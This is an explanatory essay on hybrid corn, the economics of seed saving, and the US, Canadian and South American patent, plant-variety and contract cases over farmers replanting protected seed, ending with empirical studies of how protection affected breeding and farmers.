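Henry A. Wallace, an Iowa farm journalist who later became US vice president, sold his first hybrid seed in 1924 for $1 a pound. He grew it on one acre, which Lewontin estimates brought in about $840 and cost less than $100. In 1926 Wallace founded the company that became Pioneer Hi-Bred. Public researchers did much of the breeding for these early seeds. Wallace's first hybrid had one parent from the Connecticut Experiment Station and another from a USDA breeder. From 1925 a federal programme coordinated the work of the experiment stations in the main corn states.

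Hybrid seed became widely available to farmers in the 1930s. Hybrids covered 6% of Iowa's corn land in 1935 and 90% in 1940 (Griliches 1957, *Hybrid Corn*). The number of producers entering seed in one district of the state's yield test rose from five in 1935 to 50 in 1941. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, about 150 new companies and some 40 existing seed firms went into hybrid corn from 1930 onwards. Sales passed $70 million in 1944, and by 1965 hybrids covered more than 95% of American corn land.

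Crow suggests that drought may have been the most important reason hybrids spread so quickly, because they withstood the dust-bowl years of 1934 to 1936 much better than the varieties farmers had been growing. The economic historians Meyers and Rhode found that hybrids did tolerate heat better than open-pollinated corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but they found no such advantage in other states. Drought resistance therefore probably explains less of the spread outside Iowa.

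### Griliches: profit and the pace of adoption

The economist Zvi Griliches used hybrid corn to study why new techniques spread at different speeds. In his 1957 study he took the share of corn land under hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller districts and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share of land under hybrids in year t, K is the share at which it levels off, b measures how fast farmers switched, and a fixes the curve's position in time. Griliches counted adoption as starting in the year P reached a tenth of K. The curves fitted closely, so three numbers could describe adoption in each state.

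| State | Start of adoption | Years from 12% to 88% of the final share | Final share of corn land, as estimated in 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8 | 80% |

The date when farmers in a region began planting hybrids depended mainly on seed producers. Hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing", as Griliches put it, since breeders had to develop new crosses for each climate. Seed producers went first to the areas that grew the most corn. The original discoveries came from New York and Connecticut, but commercial breeding began in the Midwest. Southern farmers started late because hybrids suited to the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s. Public experiment stations also influenced the timing by supplying inbred lines free, and states whose stations did unusually good work, such as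 Wisconsin and Minnesota, got hybrids earlier than expected from the size of their corn crop.

Farmers adopted hybrids faster where they stood to gain more. The yield of corn before hybrids arrived and the acres of corn on the average farm accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in speed between states. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960), a shorter account for scientists, put the yield advantage of hybrids at 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, which meant more extra bushels per acre on good land. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids had levelled off at 30 to 60% of the corn land because they were not profitable on the poorer fields.

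The estimates of the final share proved too low for several states, since hybrids reached more than 95% of the national crop by 1965. Griliches had warned that better hybrids would raise the final shares. His finding about profit has held up better, although he admitted that poor land and poor farmers so often went together in the United States that it was hard to tell which slowed adoption.

Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, then estimated that the research that produced hybrid corn had earned the country a return of 700% a year. The figure compares a permanent yearly benefit with all past research spending, public and private, plus interest, so each dollar of accumulated cost was bringing in about $7 a year. The internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the research would just have broken even, was far lower, at 35 to 40%. Economists have usually preferred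 this measure in later studies, but Rao, Hurley and Pardey, in *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*, point out that Griliches himself doubted its usefulness.

These are returns to society and do not measure how much the seed companies collected. Griliches thought that competition among the companies had left no abnormal profits in the long run. Lewontin answered that they were selling seed for about five times its production cost. That markup overstates profit because it also has to cover research, field tests, advertising and salesmen, but it is too large to ignore.

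### Berlan and Lewontin: was the fall in yield the purpose?

Griliches took it as common knowledge that hybrids raised yields. Berlan and Lewontin thought this assumed what needed to be proved. They accepted that particular hybrids outyielded the corn farmers had been growing, but denied that breeding hybrids was the only or best way to improve it. In their account, hybrids won because farmers have to buy new seed every year.

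The alternative was selection, in which a breeder would pick the most productive plants from an ordinary field, grow their seed together and repeat this each season. Good genes would slowly become more common, and farmers could replant the improved corn indefinitely. Before hybrids, growers had mostly selected good-looking ears for corn shows, and Berlan and Lewontin blamed this for selection's poor results. They wrote that as late as 1955 there were almost no data on how well selection for yield would work.

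They traced the neglect partly to a mistaken theory. Shull and East believed that unlike pairs of genes stimulated a plant simply by being unlike. If so, selection could achieve little, because the best plants would be those with the most unlike pairs, and their offspring would lose them. Other geneticists thought that vigour came from good copies of genes hiding bad ones, as in Wright's explanation. On this view, breeders could raise yields by collecting the good copies. Crow, who once favoured a version of the first view, reports that the evidence mainly supported the second.

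The commercial motive is well documented. East and Jones wrote that with hybrids, a seed seller could for "the first time in agricultural history" get the full benefit of a new variety. Wallace's father became US secretary of agriculture in 1921. Griliches confirms that a supporter of hybrids took charge of the department's corn research at Wallace's urging, and Lewontin says that its funding rose tenfold. Wallace was soon selling seed bred from the department's lines.

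Berlan and Lewontin also questioned how much hybrids raised yields. The carefully run Iowa yield test showed an advantage of 7 to 11% for early hybrids. A standard textbook claimed 25 to 50%, but its references led back to one official who gave no source. From 1937 to 1945, as hybrids took over the corn states, wheat yields rose by 4.4% a year and corn yields by only 2.8%. But eight years is a short period, and weather or fertiliser could account for much of the gap.

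Crow's history does not mention their essay, but it gives the breeders' case. Crow writes that selecting open-pollinated corn for yield had not worked, and that national yields had hardly risen before the 1930s. They then grew by about 1 bushel an acre each year with double crosses and by nearly 2 with single crosses. Crow grants that fertiliser, machinery and better statistics helped. To separate their effects from those of breeding, a researcher named Russell took hybrid seed stored at various dates between 1930 and 1970 and grew it all under the same conditions. Newer hybrids steadily outyielded older ones, and Russell attributed at least 60% of the improvement to genetics.

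Crow also relays an argument by the statistician R. A. Fisher for crossing inbred lines that does not depend on seed sales. The best plant in an open-pollinated field is good because of a lucky combination of genes, which breaks up in its offspring. A breeder with thousands of inbred lines can test many crosses, find an outstanding one and reproduce it exactly, as often as needed. Fisher compared this to finding the best plant in a huge population and copying it without sex.

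Russell's experiment measures progress under hybrid breeding, so it doesn't show what selection would have achieved with the same money. Crow describes a long experiment which suggests that selection was more promising than the early breeders thought. George Sprague and his colleagues selected two populations of corn over many years for how well they performed in crosses, and both kept improving. Each round took three years and needed controlled crosses and yield trials, so it was work for a research station, but farmers could still have replanted the improved corn.

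Berlan and Lewontin were therefore probably right that the ability to sell seed every year steered research towards hybrids, and that breeders put too little effort into selection. Their stronger claim, that selection would have done as well, remains unproven, and the steady gains from hybrids since the 1930s make it look doubtful. Farmers in the 1930s could choose only between hybrids and the corn they already had. In Iowa they usually tried hybrids on a small part of their land, compared the results and then switched.

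### Strengthening the barrier, or removing it

Hybrid corn both raises yields and discourages farmers from saving seed, so the argument over motives is hard to settle. Sterile seed would prevent saving without raising yields. In March 1998 the USDA and the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on a method for producing such seed, which they called control of plant gene expression. Regulators call such methods genetic use restriction technology, and opponents named the seed "terminator" seed.

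In the patented design, the plant carries a toxin gene and a stretch of DNA that keeps it switched off. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with an antibiotic, which triggers an enzyme that cuts this stretch out. The farmer's crop grows normally because the toxin gene becomes active only late in the development of the next seed. The harvested seeds still contain their oil and protein, but their embryos are dead. For the soybean breeder whose customers resold saved seed, this would raise the most it could collect from $10 to $40.95 an acre without increasing the harvest.

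No company has sold such seed. After protests by farmers' groups and development charities, Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to commercialise it. The purchase fell through that December. In 2000 the member countries of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving even field tests until they had better evidence about the risks, and reaffirmed this in 2006. Brazilian law bans the technology.

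Synthetic apomixis would let farmers save hybrid seed without losing yield. Dandelions and some other plants naturally make seeds that are clones of the mother, a process called apomixis. In 2019 Imtiyaz Khanday, Venkatesan Sundaresan and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, got rice to do the same. They disabled three genes so that the egg cell kept the mother's complete set of genes unshuffled, and switched on another gene in the egg so that it grew into an embryo without fertilisation. Fewer than a third of the seeds were clones. In 2022 a team led by French researchers raised the share above 95% in a commercial rice hybrid.

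If the method worked as well in corn, saved seed from the 10-tonne hybrid would yield 10 tonnes again, however many lines went into the hybrid. Seed companies would save money, since they could multiply a hybrid in an ordinary field instead of crossing its parents every year. But they would be selling a self-reproducing product, so they would have to rely on law or contracts to stop farmers from copying it.

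Hybrid wheat would discourage replanting in a crop whose seed farmers have long saved. As late as 1982, purchased seed covered only 10% of American wheat land, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Wheat is hard to cross on a large scale because each flower contains both male and female parts, so there is no separate tassel to remove, as there is on corn. In 2024 Corteva, which now owns Pioneer, announced a new system for producing hybrid wheat. It expected yields about 10% above those of ordinary varieties and a launch in North America as early as 2027.

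Wright's rule suggests that hybrid wheat would discourage farmers from saving seed much less than hybrid corn does. Ordinary wheat varieties are already inbred and yield well, so a hybrid's parents are nearly as productive as the hybrid. If the parents yield 50 bushels an acre and the hybrid 55, saved seed from a two-line cross would yield 52.5, which is less than 5% below the hybrid and still more than the old varieties. With wheat at $6 a bushel, the loss is worth $15 an acre, so farmers would have a reason to save seed if new hybrid seed cost over $15 an acre more than saved seed.

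## Laws, contracts and lawsuits over saved seed

Soybeans, wheat and most cotton pollinate themselves, so farmers who replant their own harvest lose little yield. Breeders of these crops have had to rely on law to keep customers buying seed each year, and before 1970 American law gave them almost no protection. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 covered only plants reproduced without seed, such as grafted fruit trees.

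### The 1970 act and the brown bag

In 1970 Congress passed the Plant Variety Protection Act for plants grown from seed. A breeder gets a certificate by showing that a variety is new, distinct, uniform and stable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Plants, Patents, and Seed Innovation in the Agricultural Industry*. Only the certificate's owner could sell the variety, reproduce it for sale, or import or export it for 18 years, a term that is now 20 years.

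The act had two large exemptions. Researchers could use a protected variety to breed new ones, and farmers could save seed and replant it on their own land. Farmers could also sell some saved seed to other farmers, as long as buyer and seller both lived mainly by growing crops for uses other than seed. Congress did not say how much they could sell.

Dennis and Becky Winterboer, who farmed 800 acres in Iowa, grew two protected soybean varieties from the seed company Asgrow, cleaned the harvest and sold it to other farmers to plant. This trade is known as brown-bagging, after the plain bags used. In 1990 they planted 265 acres and sold the entire crop of 10,529 bushels, enough seed for 10,000 acres. Their customers paid an average of $8.70 a bushel, while Asgrow charged at least $16.20. At Asgrow's price the harvest was worth over $170,000, though some of the buyers would not have paid that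 price. Asgrow sent a local farmer to buy 40 bags and had a biologist identify the varieties.

In *Asgrow Seed Company v. Winterboer* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to reject an appeals court's view that farmers could sell up to half of a protected crop as seed. The act banned growing a protected variety "as a step in marketing" it for planting, and the majority read this to cover any crop grown to be sold as seed, even if the farmer never advertises. Farmers could sell only seed they had saved to replant their own acres, for instance after a change of plans. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, admitted that nobody could make complete sense of the provision. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress presumably meant something narrower than "selling" because it chose the word "marketing".

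By then, Congress had passed an October 1994 law removing the farmer-to-farmer exemption for nearly all certificates issued after 4 April 1995. In the soybean breeder example, this raises the most the breeder can collect from $10 an acre, when farmers can resell seed freely, to $34.76, when they can only replant their own land. The breeder gets the larger sum only if farmers obey the law. Asgrow needed an undercover purchase and a laboratory test to prove its case against a couple who sold thousands of bushels of seed, and neighbours who swap a few bags are much harder to catch.

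### Patents and the one-season licence

An ordinary US patent, called a utility patent, has no exemption for saved seed. The US patent office had granted such patents on plants since the 1980s, but seed dealers doubted that they were valid. The question reached the Supreme Court after Pioneer sued a dealer, Farm Advantage, for infringing 17 patents by reselling Pioneer's hybrid corn seed without permission. Farm Advantage argued that Congress had passed special laws for plants in 1930 and 1970 and meant breeders to use only those.

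In 2001 the Court ruled six to two for Pioneer in J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred. Justice Thomas's majority opinion held that "utility patents may be issued for plants", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *J.E.M. Ag Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc*. The Court reasoned that the laws could coexist because a patent is harder to get than a certificate and gives its owner more rights. A patent holder can forbid farmers to replant saved seed, which a certificate holder must allow.

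Monsanto had been selling soybeans on those terms since 1996. Its Roundup Ready soybeans survive glyphosate, the herbicide it sold as Roundup, and growers had to sign a licence that let them plant the seed in one season only. They could eat the harvest or sell it as grain, but could not replant any of it or supply it to anyone else for planting. These terms put the farmer in the position of a corn grower who has to buy seed every year, which in the breeder's example is worth $40.95 an acre.

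A patent binds even people who have never dealt with the company, while a contract binds only those who sign it. But a contract lets the seller add terms that patent law doesn't contain, such as a right to inspect fields. Courts limit what those terms can impose. Homan McFarling, a Mississippi farmer, saved Roundup Ready soybeans after signing an agreement that set damages at 120 times the technology fee. A trial court awarded Monsanto $780,000 on that basis. In 2004 the appeals court ruled that the clause was an unenforceable penalty, and a jury later set the damages at $375,000.

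### Bowman v. Monsanto

The Indiana farmer Vernon Bowman kept to his licence for his first crop each year. He bought Roundup Ready seed, planted all of it and sold the whole harvest to a grain elevator. He considered his second, late-season crop too risky to justify the price of licensed seed, so he planted beans that the elevator sold for food and feed.

Bowman sprayed his field with glyphosate, which killed the weeds and any soybean plants without Monsanto's gene, so nearly all the surviving soybeans were the patented type. He saved their seed for the next year's late crop, sometimes adding more beans from the elevator, and did this for eight crops. Monsanto sued, and the trial court awarded it $84,456.

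Bowman's defence was patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent holder loses control of an item once it has been sold with permission. Monsanto had allowed its customers to sell their harvest to the elevator, so Bowman argued that Monsanto's rights in those beans had ended with that sale. He also argued that planting is the normal use of seed, and that banning it would create a special exception to the rule for products that copy themselves.

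All nine justices ruled against Bowman. Justice Kagan's opinion distinguishes using an item from making another one. Exhaustion applied only to the beans Bowman bought, so Monsanto could not stop him from eating them, feeding them to animals or reselling them. But a patent holder keeps the right to make new copies after a sale, and Bowman had made many new beans. The opinion cites an 1882 case about metal ties for cotton bales, in which the Court ruled that someone who bought a used tie could not make a new one from its buckle.

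Kagan added that if planting counted as mere use, a patent meant to last 20 years would in effect last for only one sale. The Court thus used Arrow's worry about selling information to interpret a patent rule.

Bowman also argued that the beans, not he, had made the copies, because soybeans sprout by themselves. Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and rejected it because Bowman had chosen the beans, timed the planting, sprayed the field and stored seed for the next year.

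Under the ruling, farmers can still grow a crop from seed they buy for planting. Monsanto's licence permits one crop, and Kagan suggested that a farmer who bought the seed without a licence could reasonably claim implied permission to grow one crop. Bowman could not use that argument, because the elevator had sold its beans for eating. He had conceded that he knew of no other farmer who planted elevator beans.

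The Court limited its decision to the facts before it, and Kagan named two situations that might be decided differently: one where the product copies itself outside the buyer's control, and one where copying is "a necessary but incidental step" in using the product for something else. For the second she pointed to copyright law, which lets the owner of a computer program make a copy if that is essential to running it. Running a downloaded AI model is similar, because the computer has to copy the weights into memory, while duplicating the file to sell it is closer to what Bowman did.

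### Schmeiser: a valid patent and nothing to pay

Nine years earlier, Canada's highest court had decided a similar case in which the farmer, Percy Schmeiser, had never bought the seed or taken a licence. Schmeiser grew canola, an oilseed, in Saskatchewan. Five farmers in his area had switched to Roundup Ready canola, for which Monsanto charged $15 an acre. Tests in 1998 showed that 95 to 98% of Schmeiser's 1,000 acres of canola was Roundup Ready.

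How the Roundup Ready canola got onto Schmeiser's land is still unclear. Seed may have blown in from the road. Schmeiser had also sprayed Roundup around power poles and in ditches beside his fields, and seed from the plants that survived may have gone into his next crop. The trial judge found that none of the sources Schmeiser suggested could account for so much Roundup Ready canola, and concluded that he knew, or should have known, what he was planting.

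In *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held by five to four that Schmeiser had infringed Monsanto's patent, which claimed a gene and the cells containing it but not the whole plant. The majority reasoned that a farmer who grows and sells plants made of patented cells is using those cells. They thought it did not matter whether Schmeiser had sprayed his crop with Roundup, because the option to do so if weeds became a problem had value. The four dissenters argued that because Canada did not allow patents on plants, a patent on a gene should not give its owner control over every plant grown from it. They would have left Monsanto to protect itself through contracts with its customers.

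Schmeiser owed nothing, however. Canadian law let Monsanto claim either its own losses or Schmeiser's profit from the invention, and it chose the profit. The court found that he had earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola, because he had sold the crop for the same price and nobody had shown that he saved money on weed control. The court's *Judgment in Appeal* (2004) set aside the trial judge's award and left each side to pay its own legal costs. Licence fees on 1,000 acres would have come to $15,000, so Monsanto might have collected something had it claimed its losses instead.

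Later defendants did worse than Schmeiser. A Canadian farmer who sold an unlicensed crop of Roundup Ready soybeans in 2004 took in $233,311.73, and the Federal Court of Canada ordered him to hand over $40,137.94 of it as profit from the infringement. In *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Rivett* (2010), the Federal Court of Appeal approved comparing the infringing crop's profit with that of an ordinary crop, the same method that had saved Schmeiser. The result depends on how much the patented trait adds to a farmer's profit, so in some seasons the patent holder's right will be worth very little.

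### How many farmers Monsanto sued

The Center for Food Safety, an American advocacy group that opposes genetically modified crops, counted more than 140 Monsanto lawsuits over saved seed by the start of 2013. The suits involved 410 farmers and 56 small farm businesses in 27 states, and the judgments on public record came to nearly $24 million. Monsanto said it had sued about 145 times since 1997 and had taken only 11 cases through a full trial.

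Most disputes never reached a court. The group estimated from Monsanto's own documents that farmers had paid between $85 million and $160 million in settlements by 2006. Monsanto's critics object mainly to these cases. The company hired investigators and ran a telephone line for tips about neighbours, and a farmer who received a demand for money had to weigh it against legal fees that could exceed the claim. Settlements were usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the farmers who paid had saved seed.

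Monsanto replied that it sold seed to more than 250,000 American farmers a year and sued very few of them, that it gave the proceeds of its lawsuits to charity, and that farmers who paid for their seed expected it to act against competitors who did not. Some defendants were plainly in the wrong. Kem Ralph, a Tennessee farmer who had saved patented seed, burned a truckload of cotton seed in defiance of a court order, and in 2003 went to prison for conspiracy to commit fraud. The small number of lawsuits is consistent with Monsanto's account, but there would also be few if most threatened farmers gave in.

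The suits were probably meant mainly as a warning to other customers, because $24 million over 15 years is little income compared with royalties. The seed company Corteva collected an estimated $1 billion in royalties on two patented crop traits in 2025 alone, according to Inari's *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026), a web page from a competitor that Corteva was suing.

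Another objection is that stray pollen or seed can leave a farmer with a patented gene without the farmer doing anything. After the Canadian ruling, ETC Group claimed in *Canadian Supreme Court Tramples Farmers' Rights* (2004) that Monsanto could now prosecute farmers for plants they had never wanted. The judges had said the case did not concern the innocent discovery of windblown plants. But they also held that a commercial grower who possesses patented plants is presumed to be using them unless the grower shows otherwise.

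American organic growers asked a court to declare in advance that Monsanto could not sue them over contamination. They lost in 2013 because Monsanto had promised not to sue over accidental traces, and the appeals court held the company to that promise. Traces meant about 1%, so a farmer with more in the field has less protection. The risk of contamination is greatest for corn and canola, whose pollen travels between fields. Soybeans pollinate themselves, so wind is unlikely to explain a field full of Roundup Ready plants.

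### Argentina and Brazil

Monsanto's method depended on a patent, but the company had no patent on the Roundup Ready soybean gene in Argentina. Argentine seed law also let farmers replant their own harvest. Roundup Ready soybeans went on sale there in 1996 and soon made up nearly the whole soybean crop, much of it grown from saved seed or from seed that dealers sold illegally in unmarked white bags. Monsanto stopped selling soybean seed in the country in 2004.

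Monsanto then tried to collect from importers in Europe, where it did have a patent. Europe imported large amounts of Argentine soybean meal for animal feed, so Monsanto had cargoes tested and sued the importers. In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled against it in a case over meal shipped to the Netherlands, because the patent protected the gene only where it was making a plant resist weedkiller, which it no longer did in ground-up meal. Monsanto returned to Argentina with a newer, patented soybean and a plan to test grain at the ports, but in 2016 the government objected to private companies inspecting the harvest. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto in 2018, stopped selling soybean seed in Argentina in 2021.

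Farmers in southern Brazil planted Roundup Ready soybeans smuggled from Argentina while the crop was still illegal. When the government legalised it, first temporarily in 2003 and then permanently in 2005, the market was already full of seed that Monsanto had never sold. Monsanto made agreements to collect royalties through the cooperatives and grain companies that bought the harvest. Farmers who declared their beans as Roundup Ready paid about 2% of the sale, and those whose undeclared beans tested positive paid 3%.

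With a fee at delivery, a farmer in the earlier example who saves seed for $2 an acre would pay $10 an acre for the first crop and up to $8 for each later one. That comes to $34.76, the same as a single sale to farmers who replant only on their own land, but the breeder can collect it even if farmers pass seed to one another. Farmers who doubt the variety or cannot borrow also find it easier to pay out of a harvest they have already sold. The system needs a legal right to charge for seed that the company did not supply, and a small number of grain buyers who will do the testing.

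Brazilian rural unions contested that right in a 2009 lawsuit, arguing that the country's plant variety law let farmers replant and sell what they grew without paying again. A judge agreed in 2012 and ordered Monsanto to refund royalties collected since 2004. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and in 2019 the Superior Court of Justice unanimously ruled for Monsanto, holding that the law's exemption for saved seed did not apply to a patented gene.

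Australian wheat breeders collect royalties on delivered grain without any patent on a gene. Growers may save seed of a protected variety for their own use, but they pay about A$3 on each tonne they deliver, roughly 1% of its price. Breeders lose some of this income because growers can misname the variety or sell the grain to a neighbour as livestock feed. But the royalty is small enough that avoiding it is often not worth the trouble.

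### Corteva v. Inari: copying from the public sample

Patenting a parent line can give competitors access to its seed, a risk that hybrid corn companies avoided by keeping their parent lines secret. A patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for others to make it, and words alone cannot describe a living plant that fully. Applicants therefore often deposit seeds with an approved collection, which must supply them to the public once the patent issues.

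Inari, a company that edits the genes of crops, ordered seeds that Corteva had deposited with the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit store of biological samples. Inari has a site in Belgium, and it sent the seeds abroad for research. In September 2023 Corteva sued in Delaware, alleging that Inari had taken its protected seeds out of the United States to edit them and patent the results. Inari answered that it had bought every sample through a public system and had not sold any product containing Corteva's inventions, and that Corteva had itself ordered thousands of competitors' samples. Inari also asked the court to cancel five of Corteva's patents and more than 230 of its plant variety certificates.

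The American government entered the case in May 2026 to argue for public access. Antitrust lawyers at the U.S. Department of Justice wrote in the *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) that ordering a deposited seed and sequencing its genes is equivalent to reading a patent, and that a court should not treat it as infringement. They took no position on what else a competitor might do with the seed, and accepted that growing it commercially during the patent's life could infringe. They were concerned about concentration in the seed industry. Four companies held 84% of the American corn seed market and 79% of the soybean seed market in 2020, and four owned 95% of the patents and certificates for corn.

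The harder question of whether a competitor may edit the deposited seed abroad was still open. In August 2026 the judge, John Murphy, threw out Inari's claims that Corteva had engaged in false advertising and abuse of process, as MLex's *Corteva wins judgment against Inari's counterclaims in US patent suit* (2026) reported. The trial began in September, but the companies settled three days into it, according to Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*, so no jury answered the question.

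The settlement's terms are confidential, but the announced parts favour Corteva. *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* (Martin 2026) reports that Inari agreed to destroy the seeds linked to Corteva and the materials it had developed from them. Inari will also transfer its intellectual property in edited versions of Corteva's "events" (particular insertions of a foreign gene into a plant). The two companies plan to negotiate some licences. A competitor that wants to start from a deposited seed now knows that the antitrust authorities consider sequencing it lawful, and that Inari, the one company to go much further, agreed to give up the results.

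## What crop data show about protection and research

In 1990 the hybrid corn company Pioneer stopped breeding hard red winter wheat and gave its breeding stock to Kansas State University. Pioneer blamed the 1970 act, which let farmers save seed of protected varieties, making it hard to stop them from selling it too. Its executives later said that farmers would pay little extra for better wheat, and that suing customers for following a tradition would damage its reputation. Soybean growers objected less to paying, partly because they already bought new corn seed every year.

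Pioneer had always spent much less on wheat than on corn. The university used the donated stock to breed two very successful varieties, so a public institution continued work that the company no longer found worthwhile.

### Wheat against corn

Researchers measure breeders' progress by growing old and new varieties side by side under the same conditions, so that differences in yield come from the genes. By this measure, breeders added 65 to 75 kilograms a hectare to American corn yields every year for about 70 years. Among wheat varieties introduced between the 1970s and the 1990s, the yearly gain was only 20.5 kilograms a hectare in Nebraska and 36.5 in Kansas.

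The gap fits the idea that protection encourages research, since hybrids protect corn breeders and American wheat breeders had almost no protection. But corn may simply respond better to breeding. Comparing wheat across countries avoids that problem. In similar trials, wheat yields rose 59 kilograms a year in France, slightly less than American corn, and 103 in Britain, much more than American corn.

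European breeders also collect more from farmers. Britain gave breeders legal rights over their varieties in 1964. In France, breeders earn a royalty on all certified seed, the only kind that dealers may sell. Since the 1990s, European rules have required farmers to pay royalties on the seed they save as well. British breeders collect an estimated 90% of what farmers owe them, although some farmers avoid paying by saying they planted an unprotected variety.

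The European trials show that wheat's biology does not prevent rapid improvement. They are weaker evidence that royalties caused the faster gains. The charge on saved seed came too late to affect most of the varieties tested, and Britain's main wheat breeding institute was public until Unilever bought it in 1987. Wheat also yields much more in Britain and France than on the Great Plains, so the same percentage improvement adds more kilograms there.

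### Why the 1970 act did little for wheat

A change of law within one country is a better test, because the crop and the climate stay the same. Alston and Venner (2000), in *The Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act on Wheat*, looked for signs that the 1970 act had encouraged wheat breeding.

In their model, a breeder licenses a new variety to seed companies, which compete to sell it. Each company pays a fixed cost F to start producing the variety and passes on a share α of the premium that farmers pay for it. Companies keep entering until none makes a profit, which leaves the premium at

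r = √(bF / (1 − α))

where b is how far the premium has to fall to sell one more unit of seed. If anyone can start producing the seed for nothing, F is zero and so is the premium. A law can help the breeder by making entry harder (a higher F) or by making companies hand over more of what they collect (a higher α).

Alston and Venner found that the US Plant Variety Protection Act did not appear to raise private spending on wheat breeding and had no measurable effect on yields in trials or on farms. Public spending did rise, and private varieties spread from 3% of American wheat land in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s. From these results, they concluded that companies had used the act's certificates mainly for marketing.

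The act's standards help explain this. A variety qualified if it looked different from existing ones, even if the difference had no value to a farmer. One soybean variety apparently qualified because of its flower colour, and in Iowa's 1994 public trials 30 soybean varieties shared a single set of genes. A breeder who made a real improvement could expect near-copies soon afterwards.

Earlier studies of other crops had also mostly found no significant effect on yields, though they had few years of data. Kolady and Lesser (2007), however, used trials of soft white winter wheat in Washington State and found in *But Are They Meritorious?* that the act had contributed to better varieties. Their evidence comes from one type of wheat in one state, while Alston and Venner looked at the whole country.

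### Sorting crops by their flowers

The best test so far uses the extension of ordinary patents to plants. In 1985 an appeals board at the US patent office surprised the seed trade by ruling that breeders could patent seeds and plants. Patents let breeders forbid replanting, which mattered most for crops whose seed farmers had been saving. In 1982 farmers planted saved seed on most wheat land but only 5% of corn land.

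*Flowers of Invention* (Moscona 2026) compares how the two kinds of crop changed after 1985, sorting them by their flowers. Crops in the first group, such as wheat, barley, beans and carrots, have male and female parts in the same flower. Crops in the second, such as corn, spinach, squashes and cucumbers, have separate male and female flowers and are easier to cross. Sorting by whether hybrids existed would be misleading, because companies choose which hybrids to develop partly by expected profit. If patents encourage breeding, the first group should gain relative to the second after 1985. Lasting biological differences between the groups cannot produce that result, because the method compares changes over time.

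Moscona measured invention by counting new commercial varieties of 113 crops from 1975 to 1995, using a USDA list obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Patent counts would not have worked because breeders could not get patents before the ruling.

Before 1985 breeders released many more varieties of corn-type crops than of wheat-type crops, and releases in the two groups followed similar trends. In the ten years after the ruling, releases of wheat-type crops rose by 119% relative to corn-type crops, or about 11 extra varieties for the average crop. By the early 1990s wheat-type crops had caught up, and releases of corn-type crops had not fallen.

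Moscona then tested whether the ability to stop seed saving caused the effect, because patents also make inventors publish their methods, which could have helped other breeders. The effect came from crops that farmers replant every year or two. For perennials, which give farmers little reason to save seed, it was indistinguishable from zero.

Share prices show the same pattern. When a company received a patent on a wheat-type crop, its daily return over the next two days was about 0.6 percentage points higher than before, after allowing for the wider market. Patents on corn-type hybrids had almost no effect on returns. Certificates under the 1970 act also had almost no effect, which agrees with Alston and Venner's finding for wheat.

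Private research spending on wheat-type crops pulled ahead of spending on the others by 1986, while public spending did not change significantly. The spending data cover only projects with some public money, so they leave out research funded entirely by companies. National yields of wheat-type crops rose by about 11% relative to the others. That estimate is less secure than the one for new varieties and is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis.

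Genetically modified crops cannot explain the results, because the first went on sale only in 1994. Breeders had produced some hybrids of wheat-type crops using plants that make no pollen, but leaving those crops out changed little. Leaving out the quarter of crops with the most new varieties reduced the effect to about 75%.

Because the method compares two groups of crops, a shift of research from one to the other could look like an increase in total research. Moscona thinks this unlikely, because private spending on breeding was growing fast and releases of corn-type crops held up. Counting varieties also gives a near-copy the same weight as a real advance. The yield estimate is therefore an important check, but it is one of the less certain results. Wheat may have benefited less than the average suggests, since Pioneer abandoned it five years after patents became available.

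### Whether farmers gained

Patents could have left farmers worse off even if breeders invented more, because companies could also charge more for seed they would have developed anyway. Moscona tested this using land prices, which reflect the profits buyers expect from farming after paying for seed.

For each American county, Moscona used soil, climate and 1984 crop prices to estimate how much of the land was best suited to wheat-type crops. He then compared counties within the same state to keep regional differences from distorting the result. After 1985, but not before, land values rose faster in counties with more land suited to those crops. The average county gained 7.4%. The national gain was about $80 billion in 2002, assuming that land suited only to corn-type crops neither gained nor lost value.

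Farmers in a county entirely suited to wheat-type crops spent about 10% more on seed than they would have in a county with no land suited to them, while spending on other supplies did not rise similarly. The figure combines higher prices with more frequent purchases, and Moscona could not separate them because seed price records from before 1985 are scarce. Profits rose overall, but the gains came from the quarter of counties with the largest farms. In the other counties, the estimated gain was small and could easily have been zero.

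### How much protection is best

Moscona's results suggest that some protection was better than almost none, but they do not show how much would be best. Lence, Hayes and colleagues (2002) tried to answer that with a simulation in *Welfare Impacts of Property Rights in the Seed Industry*. They measure protection by the highest mark-up a breeder can charge before copiers undercut it, as a multiple of the cost of producing the seed. The mark-up is limited to the copier's extra production cost plus the expected penalty for copying. For example, if a bag costs the breeder $10 to produce and a copier $12, and the copier has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $40 penalty on it, the breeder can charge up to $16, a mark-up of 0.6.

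Companies in the model race to breed a variety that yields 20% more, and the winner gets 17 years of protection. A higher mark-up attracts more research, so the variety arrives sooner. It also makes the seed more expensive, so farmers use less of it and grow less grain. The combined gain to farmers, consumers and seed companies is largest at a mark-up of about 1.6. The gain to farmers and consumers alone is largest at about 1.2, so up to that point stronger protection benefits them as well as the companies.

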